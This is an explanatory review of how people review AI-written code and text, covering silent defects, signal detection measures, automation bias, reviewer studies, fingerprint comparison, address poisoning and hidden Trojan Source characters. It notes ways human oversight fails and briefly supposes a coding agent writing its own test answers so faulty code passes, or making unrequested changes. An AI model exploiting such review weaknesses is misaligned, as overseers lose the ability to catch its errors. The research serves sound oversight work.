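# Interfaces for human review of AI-generated text and code that is subtly wrong

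## What a reviewer judges and how missed errors are counted

In human review of AI output, a person approves or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. The output may be a clause in a contract, a change to a program or an action such as a payment. Many software teams had a second programmer read each change before it joined the shared code long before AI could write any. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, can now write entire changes by themselves. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta (2026) write in *From Code Review to Code Critique* that agents produce more code than traditional peer review can handle.

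Some bad output is easy to reject because the program crashes or the text contradicts itself. A near miss is harder to reject because it matches what the requester wanted in almost every respect but is wrong in one that matters. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a study of what practitioners write online about review, mention other purposes of review, including knowledge transfer, the training of newcomers and governance. With a near miss, though, the review succeeds only if the reviewer rejects the output.

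### Diffs and pull requests

A diff shows the lines added, removed or changed between two versions of a file. Added lines usually have a plus sign and a green background, and removed lines have a minus sign and a red background. A pull request is a proposed code change that its author submits for review before it is merged into the shared code. It typically includes the diff, a title, a description, automatic test results and a comment thread.

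Suppose an online shop charges 4.90 euros for delivery and wants to make delivery free on orders of 50 euros or more. The owner asks a coding agent for the change, and the agent submits this diff:

```
  delivery_fee = 4.90
+ if order_total > 50:
+     delivery_fee = 0
```

The code uses `>`, which means "more than", but the shop needed `>=`, which means "this much or more". The rest of the change is correct. It touches only the necessary lines and includes a test, a small program that runs the code on a sample input and checks the answer. The test checks that an order of 60 euros ships free, and it passes. The code also correctly charges for delivery on an order of 40 euros. Only a customer whose basket comes to exactly 50 euros gets the wrong price. An error like this, which passes the checks that the reviewer sees, is called a silent defect.

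The diff doesn't show that the comparison sign is wrong. A diff compares new code with old code, and the old code had no rule about free delivery. The correct version would have appeared as the same two green lines with one extra character. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the diff with something outside it.

### Reference and intent

Sometimes that outside thing is a reference, a correct version to compare the output against. If a lawyer has approved a contract and an AI system then reformats it, the approved draft is the reference, and any altered word in the new file is an error. The comparison has a definite answer and requires no understanding of contract law, so a program can do it.

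More often the reviewer has to judge the output against intent, which is what the person who asked for the work wanted, including requirements that nobody wrote down. Intent can't be compared directly with the output, so the reviewer has to work out what the person wanted, work out what the code does, and decide whether they agree, and can go wrong at any of these steps. In the shop's case, the words "50 euros or more" settle what should happen at exactly 50, but not whether the 50 euros count before or after a discount voucher. The owner may have a firm view and never have mentioned it, or may have no view until a customer complains.

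Maddila and colleagues similarly distinguish a summary of a code change, which describes what changed, from its intent, which explains why. In their example, the change adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service, and the intent is to keep the application from hanging when that service stops responding. A reviewer who has only the summary can confirm the timeout's length but can't tell whether it is appropriate.

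The Meta team also describes two ways in which an agent's work drifts from intent. The agent may fail to follow stated or implied instructions, as the shop's agent did, or it may make changes that nobody requested, some harmful and some useful. The wrong comparison sign is easier to miss than an unrequested change because it sits in lines that the reviewer expected to see. When the team built a benchmark for AI reviewers from real human review comments, it dropped the comments whose point nobody could determine from the diff alone, so some of reviewers' objections evidently rest on knowledge that the diff does not contain.

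How well a reviewer knows the intent of a change depends on who the reviewer is. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who invoked the agent knows the intent first-hand, but may start reading the code expecting it to be right. An outside reviewer starts without that expectation, but has to work out the intent from the request and the description.

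A team can turn part of an intent into a reference by writing down examples with their answers: the customer pays for delivery on an order of 49.99 euros, but orders of 50.00 and 60.00 euros ship free. A program can then run the shop's code on all three examples and reveal the error immediately. But someone who knows the intent has to supply the answers. If the agent that got the rule wrong also writes the answers, it may record that the customer pays for delivery on an order of 50 euros, and the faulty code will pass.

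### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To test whether an interface helps, a researcher can give reviewers a mix of faulty and correct outputs and record their verdicts. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, such as whether a listener reports hearing a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and industrial inspection among its later uses. In review, the "signal" is the error, so a "yes" is a rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, uses the same convention.

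In the theory, each output leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct code looks odd and a near miss looks fine. The reviewer rejects whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. Two separate quantities therefore lie behind every set of verdicts. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from faulty outputs and the average impression from correct ones, in standard deviations. Strictness is a matter of where the reviewer puts the threshold: a strict reviewer rejects on slight suspicion. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

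d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones.

For example, a reviewer who sees 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, might reject 4 of the faulty ones and 5 of the 90 correct ones. The hit rate is then 40% and the false alarm rate about 5.6%. The corresponding z values are −0.25 and −1.59, so d′ is about 1.3. If the hit rate rises to 60% after the team installs a new interface, the reviewer may only have become stricter, without getting better at telling faulty changes from correct ones. With the same d′, a hit rate of 60% implies a false alarm rate of about 14%, so the reviewer would reject 12 or 13 correct changes instead of 5.

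| Reviewer | Faulty changes rejected, of 10 | Correct changes rejected, of 90 | d′ | Right verdicts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new interface | 4 | 5 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Stricter, with the same sensitivity | 6 | 12 or 13 | 1.3 | 83 or 84 |
| More sensitive, with the same false alarms | 6 | 5 | 1.8 | 91 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | cannot be calculated | 90 |

A study that reports only the number of errors caught cannot distinguish a stricter reviewer from a more sensitive one, so it cannot show that an interface improved anyone's judgement. Overall accuracy is no better. If 10 of the 100 items contain errors, a person who approves everything without reading gets 90 verdicts right, one more than the reviewer who was trying. That person's score rises as errors become rarer.

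Being stricter can still be worth it. If a missed error does far more harm than a needless second look, catching two more errors may justify seven or eight more false rejections. But a manager can get that result without a new interface by telling reviewers to be more suspicious. Confusing the threshold with sensitivity also leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, and remedies that would not help with declining sensitivity have worked on it.

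The experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that the design of an AI aid can by itself move the threshold. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some unaided and some with AI help that the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. With each of the three designs that included a recommendation, people were more willing to declare the theme present than people without any aid were. A design that offered evidence but no recommendation did not change the threshold significantly. Neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed the effect. A "hit" in this task was finding a theme, so the result cannot be converted into a rate of approving bad code. Each person made 20 judgements, so the experiment could also have missed a modest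 difference in sensitivity.

The formula separates sensitivity from strictness cleanly only if a reviewer's impressions of faulty and correct outputs are both normally distributed with the same spread. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, researchers cannot test that assumption with yes-or-no verdicts and need graded ratings, such as how sure the reviewer is. d′ is also unstable in small samples. If the reviewer in the example had caught one more of the ten faulty changes, d′ would have risen from 1.3 to 1.6.

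*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later presented a framework that separates error detection from a more demanding goal it calls synergy. An overseer who rejects every output detects every error, but synergy also requires trusting the right outputs, and the person and the system may then do better together than either would alone.

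### Automation bias and overreliance

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that industrial companies install automatic process control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. To do so, the operator needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. When a computer can generate target values for a display, it can also compare them with the readings and sound the alarm. That leaves the person to decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task wherever the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough. The shop's owner is in a better position than that operator, because the agent is there to write code faster and the owner knows what "50 euros or more" means.

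In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary used later. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglect of automation "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and to miss what it does not flag. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the aid gave no warning. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the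 aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one.

On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each recommendation reduced errors of either kind. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced only errors of commission. The participants in these experiments were undergraduates doing an artificial task,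 and a programmer reading a pull request has more time and more at stake.

In the shop example, suppose an AI reviewer comments on the agent's change before the owner sees it. If the AI questions a variable name but not the comparison sign, and the owner takes that to mean the sign is correct, the owner makes an error of omission. If the AI recommends approval and the owner agrees even though `> 50` is visible, the owner makes an error of commission. A wrong warning can also lead someone to reject correct code, so automation bias can raise the false alarm rate as well as lower the hit rate.

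Overreliance, in the sense most useful for review, is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Automation bias is only one possible cause of this outcome. The reviewer who rejected 4 of 10 faulty changes overrelied on the other 6, but perhaps not because they deferred to the AI. Someone who distrusts the agent and reads every line can still overlook a missing equals sign, and would have overlooked it in a colleague's code too. Skitka could attribute the extra misses to the aid because a group without it faced the same six events. Without such a comparison, a count of wrongly approved outputs doesn't show whether reviewers trusted the AI too much or did not see the error.

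## Where review breaks down when the code looks right

The number of wrongly approved outputs shows how often review fails, but fixing it also requires knowing what the reviewer did before approving. The reviewer may have seen that the automatic tests passed and looked no further, checked the change carefully but concentrated on a part that was correct, or looked at the error and taken it for correct behaviour. A reminder to slow down might help a reviewer who relied on the tests, but it would do little for one who was already checking the wrong part carefully.

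### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and recorded what they did between receiving a coding agent's work and handing it over. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The tasks resembled parts of a gym's software, such as working out what a member owes or who is next on a waiting list. For each task, the participant asked the agent to write a single function, and the agent edited the file directly.

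The researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce. Of each participant's six tasks, two came with correct code, two with code that had a silent defect, and two with code so plainly broken that the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Nobody could finish a task until the checks passed, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They did three tasks, saw how their solutions had fared, and did three more.

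One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Participants repaired the defect in 28 (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43. The 39% is a kind of hit rate, but d′ cannot be calculated because the paper gives no matching false alarm rate, such as how often participants rejected or broke correct code.

### The stages of a successful check

One of the silent defects was in a function that had to add up a member's approved charges, leave out cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The agent's version left out refunds too, so if a member paid 30 euros and got all of it back, the total would still be 30.

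Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose the defect. A test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement but passes because the code handles cancellations correctly. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. The participant then has to notice the wrong total, correct the refund rule and check the correction. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

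Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got. For each step, the right-hand column below shows how many attempts ended in faulty code because the participant did not complete it.

| Step | Attempts that completed it | Attempts that failed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Make some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 6 |
| Check a risk that arises from the requirements | 40 | 23 |
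| Produce evidence that reveals the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognise the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Repair it | 26 | 4 |

In two further attempts participants repaired the defect without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

Most participants did look for problems, but in 23 of the 43 failures they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to "check" the solution. In another five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. About two thirds of the failures therefore came from looking in the wrong place. In six others, participants did not look beyond the compulsory check, and in five they misread output that exposed the defect. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. A reviewer who can reject a pull request without fixing it would have succeeded in those four cases, and counting them as successes gives a hit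 rate of 45%.

These counts are based on visible actions, so someone who read the code closely, decided it was fine and typed nothing would look much like someone who had barely read it. Reading and thinking do seem to have mattered, because participants spent 62% of the time without typing in attempts where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% in attempts where they missed it.

The refund defect was also the easiest of the six, and 9 of 12 people resolved it. In the hardest task, the function had to merge overlapping class times. The agent wrote `<=` instead of `<`, so the function also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Only 1 of 12 people caught this mistake, which is nearly the same as the online shop's `>` in place of `>=`. With a dozen people per task, the individual rates are rough, but they vary enough that the overall 39% depends as much on the chosen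 defects as on the participants.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Performance also improved after participants had seen their first results. They succeeded in 10 of 36 attempts in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, since more than nine in ten had done so from the start. The clearest gain was in recognising the defect. Participants misread evidence that revealed it in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. But some had also learned what kind of experiment they were in, a warning that programmers don't get at work. One said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

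### Confidence, time and visible failures

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so an interface that makes reviewers more confident does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among 86 programmers judging assertions, which are statements in code of what a result must satisfy. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both sets of judgments.

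The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis offers an explanation in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it, or the change will probably not work, but a reviewer can approve a change in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Spinellis also cites experiments in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and suggests that the same illusion extends to algorithms and software design. The extension to software is an analogy, but it fits the report of one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, who had understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted it after running the tests.

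How thoroughly people felt they had checked was a better guide to whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. On average, they rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they had resolved it and 3.49 when they had not. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may itself make a person feel thorough.

The two outcomes differed more in how long the attempts took. Attempts in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, and the others took 5.8. The longer average includes time spent repairing the code and testing the repair, which someone who had noticed nothing had no reason to do. It therefore doesn't follow that five more minutes of review would have led participants to resolve the defect in the other attempts.

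Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether one obvious mistake makes people more careful with the next piece of code. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty. The researchers suggest that a visible failure prompts closer scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to end it.

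But the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, who always encountered the silent defect at the end of a round, when they may have been tired. Fading vigilance also doesn't explain the full drop, because participants who had not yet encountered the visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to that level rather than fallen to 9%. The researchers call the result suggestive.

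### Whether people skim AI-written code

Public review records give some support to the common complaint that people skim AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

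Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop inspecting code closely after a run of good experiences. But they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and reviewers would also approve more code and comment less if it had. The fall in comments therefore doesn't show that habituation is the cause.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but they note that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of merged agent-written pull requests became more common over time, which runs against habituation. In mid-2025, more than half had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to near 14%, about the same as for human-written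 ones.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block the AI-authored change and 19.4% would block the human-authored one. These answers describe what reviewers intend to do, and neither the survey nor the public records can show where they looked.

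In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether people read code differently when they are told that AI generated it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI assistants were in common use, and the researchers had added some faults. They then labelled some passages as AI-generated. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how people read it could not come from the code itself.

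The researchers measured how long participants' eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than scanning. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially complex ones. On a 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of the jumps did not change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had spent more time on it without reading it more closely.

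That is evidence against the idea that people skim code because they believe an AI wrote it. It doesn't show that the extra time was useful, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the faults, and told them it would not be measured. The extra time may not all have been a sign of suspicion, either. The label was highlighted and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check whether the tool had done what its user asked.

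The length of eye jumps is also an uncertain measure of care. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found that, across the whole group, the jumps were shorter when people resolved a silent defect. The difference disappeared when they compared each person's successes with their own failures. Two reviews with equally long jumps may therefore differ in how likely they are to catch an error.

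*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did measure verdicts. The researchers asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed code revision labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This suggests that a banner announcing "written by AI" would do little to help the shop owner catch the wrong comparison sign.

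### Requirements that the reviewer does not know

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had every requirement in writing and could reopen the list at any time. Programmers often lack such a list, particularly for security, where a program can work perfectly and still be unsafe. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers using ready-made security functions in Java. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer completed one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without it. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be assessed for security.

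In the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution to either task. In the connection task, for example, all 44 developers left out a check that the certificate the program receives belongs to the intended server. Without that check, an attacker can pose as the server and intercept the traffic. The program runs normally either way, so the developer has no failed test or odd-looking line to notice.

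Few developers realised that anything was missing. They said their own solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 cases. Only two deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot; another five mentioned it in words copied from the task description. One of the two asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code from a security perspective, received advice about storing credentials safely, and ended the task without acting on it. The other asked Copilot to recheck the connection code, and it removed a serious flaw that it had introduced.

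Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to "security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an insecure or unspecified encryption protocol but only 42% of the missing server checks, and it did not mention several of the flaws in the Gmail programs. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current assistant would find.

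The developers in this study were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, and those without Copilot made most of the same mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of overreliance on AI. It does show a second way people can end up looking in the wrong place. A participant who forgot to test refunds could have found the rule by rereading the brief, but a developer who has never heard of the server check would not learn what to test by rereading anything, taking more time or being more suspicious.

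### Which failure each remedy addresses

Proposals for better review interfaces differ mainly in which of these failures they try to prevent. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an AI output, is meant for reviewers who stop once they see a check pass. Stopping there accounted for only 6 of 43 failures among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. This step would help more if it also made reviewers say what might be wrong, because they could then test for that problem instead of running a generic check.

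Marking the code that needs attention is meant to help people who are willing to check but don't know where to start. It could have directed a participant to the refund rule if the marking method had some basis for flagging that line. An AI reviewer can also choose which risk to check, run the test and interpret the result, and a team may let it approve the change. The review then depends on the AI getting each of those steps right.

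Other proposals try to make mistakes easier to recognise by changing the evidence shown to the reviewer. An interface that shows what the code does with particular inputs might display a charge and an equal refund beside a total of 30 euros. A participant wouldn't have to invent that test, but would still have to notice that the total should be zero. For generated text, sources and tracked changes similarly put the evidence beside the sentence it supports or contradicts. Before an agent acts, an interface can let a person approve the consequence, such as a charge of 4.90 euros to a particular customer, instead of the commands that lead to it.

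Exact comparison by machine removes most of the steps at once, but it needs a correct version to compare against. It could not have found the refund defect, because the participants had a list of requirements but no correct version of the function.

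## The case for leaving exact comparison to machines

When a correct version exists, many security researchers would have software make the comparison instead of the reviewer. People often judge two nearly identical items to be the same, even when their only task is to find a difference. A program compares every character, and fatigue doesn't affect it. On this view, software should make every comparison that has a definite answer, and people should judge only the rest. Most of the evidence comes from a task much simpler than code review, in which people check whether two short strings match.

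### Key fingerprints

Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages with the recipient's public key, a long number that the recipient can share openly, so that only the recipient can read them. An attacker who controls the connection can pass off another key as the recipient's, then read the messages and forward them without either person noticing. The two people can rule this out by comparing key fingerprints, which are short strings that software computes from the keys. Two different keys will almost never have the same fingerprint. In Signal and WhatsApp, each phone shows 60 digits in 12 groups of five, and if all the digits match, nobody has swapped a key.

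Each phone's 60-digit key fingerprint is a reference for the other's, and a single differing digit means they don't match. An attacker can't realistically find a key with exactly the right fingerprint, but can look for one whose fingerprint is similar. Software that compares all 60 digits will reject that key, but a person who glances only at the beginning and end may accept it. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *Let's run a usability study*, one contributor doubted that such near matches would fool anyone who did more than a cursory check, and another wouldn't believe that without a study.

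### How often people accept a near match

In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues asked 1,047 people to compare a fingerprint on a pictured business card with one on a pictured phone. The experiment covered six text formats: hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f), Base32 (a wider mix of letters and digits), plain digits, two word lists, and grammatical but meaningless computer-generated sentences. Each person made 40 comparisons that counted, ten in each of four formats, and one in every ten was a near match. The near matches agreed with the real fingerprint at both ends and in part of the middle, so about 29% of the underlying information differed.

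People accepted 10.4% of the near matches in hexadecimal, 6.3% in plain digits and 3.0% in sentences. A change in a sentence replaces a whole word, which is easier to see than a changed character. But people also rejected 1.5% of the matching sentences, compared with 0.3% of the matching digits, mostly when a long sentence broke across lines on the phone. Digits score slightly higher than sentences on d′, about 4.3 compared with 4.1, which measures how well people tell matches from near matches regardless of how strict they are. People may therefore have caught more attacks with sentences only because they judged them more strictly.

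People did much worse when the comparison was a chore within another job. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) had 661 people play an accountant updating employees' social security numbers. Each of the 30 updates required a fingerprint check, and one of the fingerprints was an attack. The researchers tested five text formats and three kinds of picture, including unicorns. In the best configuration 6% of attacks succeeded, and in the worst 72% did. Cranor, one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Real humans, simulated attacks* that the text formats all had similar miss rates. Pictures were faster to compare, but their miss rates varied more, and people missed the most attacks with unicorns. People also made more mistakes when picking the matching fingerprint from several than when saying whether two were the same.

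One experiment is evidence against leaving exact comparison to machines. Livsey, Petrie and colleagues (2021), in *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, gave 62 people fingerprints of only five words. Each person compared 20 pairs by reading and another 20 by listening to one of the two fingerprints. Each set included two attacks, in which the third and fourth words were wrong. The median number of missed attacks was zero in both conditions. Listening led to more false alarms, perhaps because people misheard words, although they found it less mentally demanding than reading. Most people can reliably compare short fingerprints made of familiar units, although two wrong words out of five is a large difference.

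*The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) reports a test in which 162 people compared key fingerprints in the Signal and WhatsApp style. Each person compared 20 pairs of a single length, either 20, 40 or 60 digits: 12 identical pairs, 4 unrelated pairs and 4 near matches that differed only in one group of five digits just after the midpoint. The d′ values in the table below are calculated from the pooled error rates.

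| Length | Groups that differed | Near matches accepted | Identical pairs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 1 of 4 | 13.2% | 0.9% | 3.5 |
| 40 digits | 1 of 8 | 30.9% | 2.7% | 2.4 |
| 60 digits | 1 of 12 | 43.5% | 2.0% | 2.2 |

Here people did get worse at telling the pairs apart, not just more lenient. But the averages don't show how much people differed. With 60 digits, 21 of 54 people caught all four near matches and 17 caught none. Some of those 17 may have had a habit, such as checking only the ends, that made them miss every change in the middle.

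Length may not be the only cause, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because one wrong group is a quarter of a 20-digit fingerprint but only a twelfth of a 60-digit one. Across the experiments, people missed more attacks as the changed share shrank. They missed very few when 40% of the words differed, 3% to 10% when 29% of the information did, and 44% when a twelfth of the digits did. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish a general rule, and the 72% in Tan and colleagues' worst configuration shows that format and setting matter too. But if the pattern holds, one altered word in a ten-page contract would be even harder to catch.

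These rates may also overstate how well people detect attacks in daily life. In pilot tests, Dechand and colleagues found that participants caught more attacks when attacks were frequent, and all the experiments used more attacks than a person would normally encounter. Most people never compare fingerprints at all. Among Livsey and colleagues' participants, 82% had never done so, although 87% thought private messaging was important.

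### Stopping at the first difference

Turner and colleagues also timed the comparisons. With 60 digits, the median time was 3.4 seconds for unrelated fingerprints, 8.9 for near matches and 10.7 for identical ones. Unrelated fingerprints took about the same time whatever their length. The researchers conclude that people stop as soon as they see a difference. Two unrelated strings usually differ within the first few digits, but confirming that two strings are identical requires reading to the end.

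Rejecting a match takes much less work than accepting one, because a single wrong digit justifies rejection, whereas acceptance requires every digit to agree. Anyone who gives up early will accept. Turner and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that attention is highest at the beginning of a string and declines towards the end. A near match takes almost as long to check as a true match because the first difference appears late, when some people are no longer looking closely.

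Code review has a similar imbalance. A reviewer can reject a pull request after finding one clear bug, but approving it implies that they have considered everything that matters. The comparison is loose because code, unlike a string of digits, has a meaning that guides the reader.

People's comparison errors also make the 60 digits less secure than the designers intended. Turner and colleagues calculate that matching all 60 digits would take an attacker about 65,000 times more work than finding a near match that fools roughly 40% of people, though both would take an enormous amount of work.

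Signal and WhatsApp already let one phone scan a square barcode on the other's screen and compare the whole fingerprint, so a near match fails like any other mismatch. This works best when the two people are in the same place, and many users of secure messaging are not. They could instead type the other person's fingerprint into a device that compares the two, but *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (2026) points out that people make copying errors and that the device itself may be untrustworthy. The paper explores laying one string over the other, so that people look for a mismatch in one place instead of two. The security researchers' view needs a fallback for cases where people can't rely on a machine, and the experiments suggest using short strings and displaying any difference as large as possible.

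### Payment addresses that look alike

People send cryptocurrency to an address, which on the Ethereum network is a string of about 40 random-looking characters. Most wallets, the programs people use to send it, display only the first and last few characters. In a scam called address poisoning, the scammer plants a lookalike of an address the victim has paid before in the victim's transaction history. The two look the same on the shortened display, so the victim may later copy the wrong one and make a payment they generally cannot reverse.

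Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, found more than 56 million poisoning transfers between November 2022 and May 2025, and 4,209 payments, worth about $166 million, that victims had sent to scammers by mistake. That is about one payment for every 13,000 attempts, so people avoid the scam nearly every time they meet it. The scam is still profitable because attempts cost little and a single mistaken payment can be very large. Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, examined Ethereum transactions that succeeded but had no effect beyond the payment of fees, and attributed 53% of them to address poisoning.

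One payment accounts for about $70 million of the losses. In May 2024, the victim first sent a small amount to the correct address, possibly as a test. Within minutes a lookalike address appeared in the transaction history, which strangers can add to. About an hour later the victim copied the lookalike from the history and sent the full sum there. If the small payment was a test, it was a sensible precaution and it worked, but it couldn't protect against copying the wrong address later. Software that compared the copied address with the wrong entry in the history would have found an exact match, so it needs a reference that outsiders can't alter, such as a contact the user saved earlier.

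Many wallets could take over more of this work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of wallet security, lists scannable codes and short-range radio as ways to avoid altered addresses, and readable names as a way to help users notice them, though the names have weaknesses too. Wallets can also check addresses against a list of known scams. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested browser-extension wallets and found that 29 gave no warning about payments to known phishing addresses. Ten others could recognise such addresses, but seven of them caught fewer than 9% on average and none reported in the previous two months.

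A wallet can catch a lookalike address without a list of known bad addresses, which will always lag behind the scammers. Dau and colleagues' detection program searches for pairs of different addresses that share at least their first three and last three characters. A wallet could run a similar check before each payment, display the two addresses in full and mark where they differ.

### When the screen differs from what runs

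In all these cases, the difference was visible to anyone who looked at the right characters. *Trojan Source* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, describes how source code can hide a difference completely. Text files may contain invisible characters that control whether text runs left to right or right to left, which writers need when they mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. In a program, these characters can make the screen show code in one order while the computer reads it in another. The shop's owner might see a correct rule for free delivery while the shop's program applies a different one. Reading more slowly would not help, because the error isn't on the screen.

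Software can easily find the characters and then display them as visible marks, warn the reviewer or refuse the file. After Boucher and Anderson published their work, GitHub added a warning to files that contain them, and the Rust programming language's standard tools began to reject them by default in comments and quoted text. This defence doesn't need a correct copy of the program, because software can apply the rule "no hidden direction marks in code" to any file. Some files with legitimate Arabic or Hebrew text will set off false alarms.

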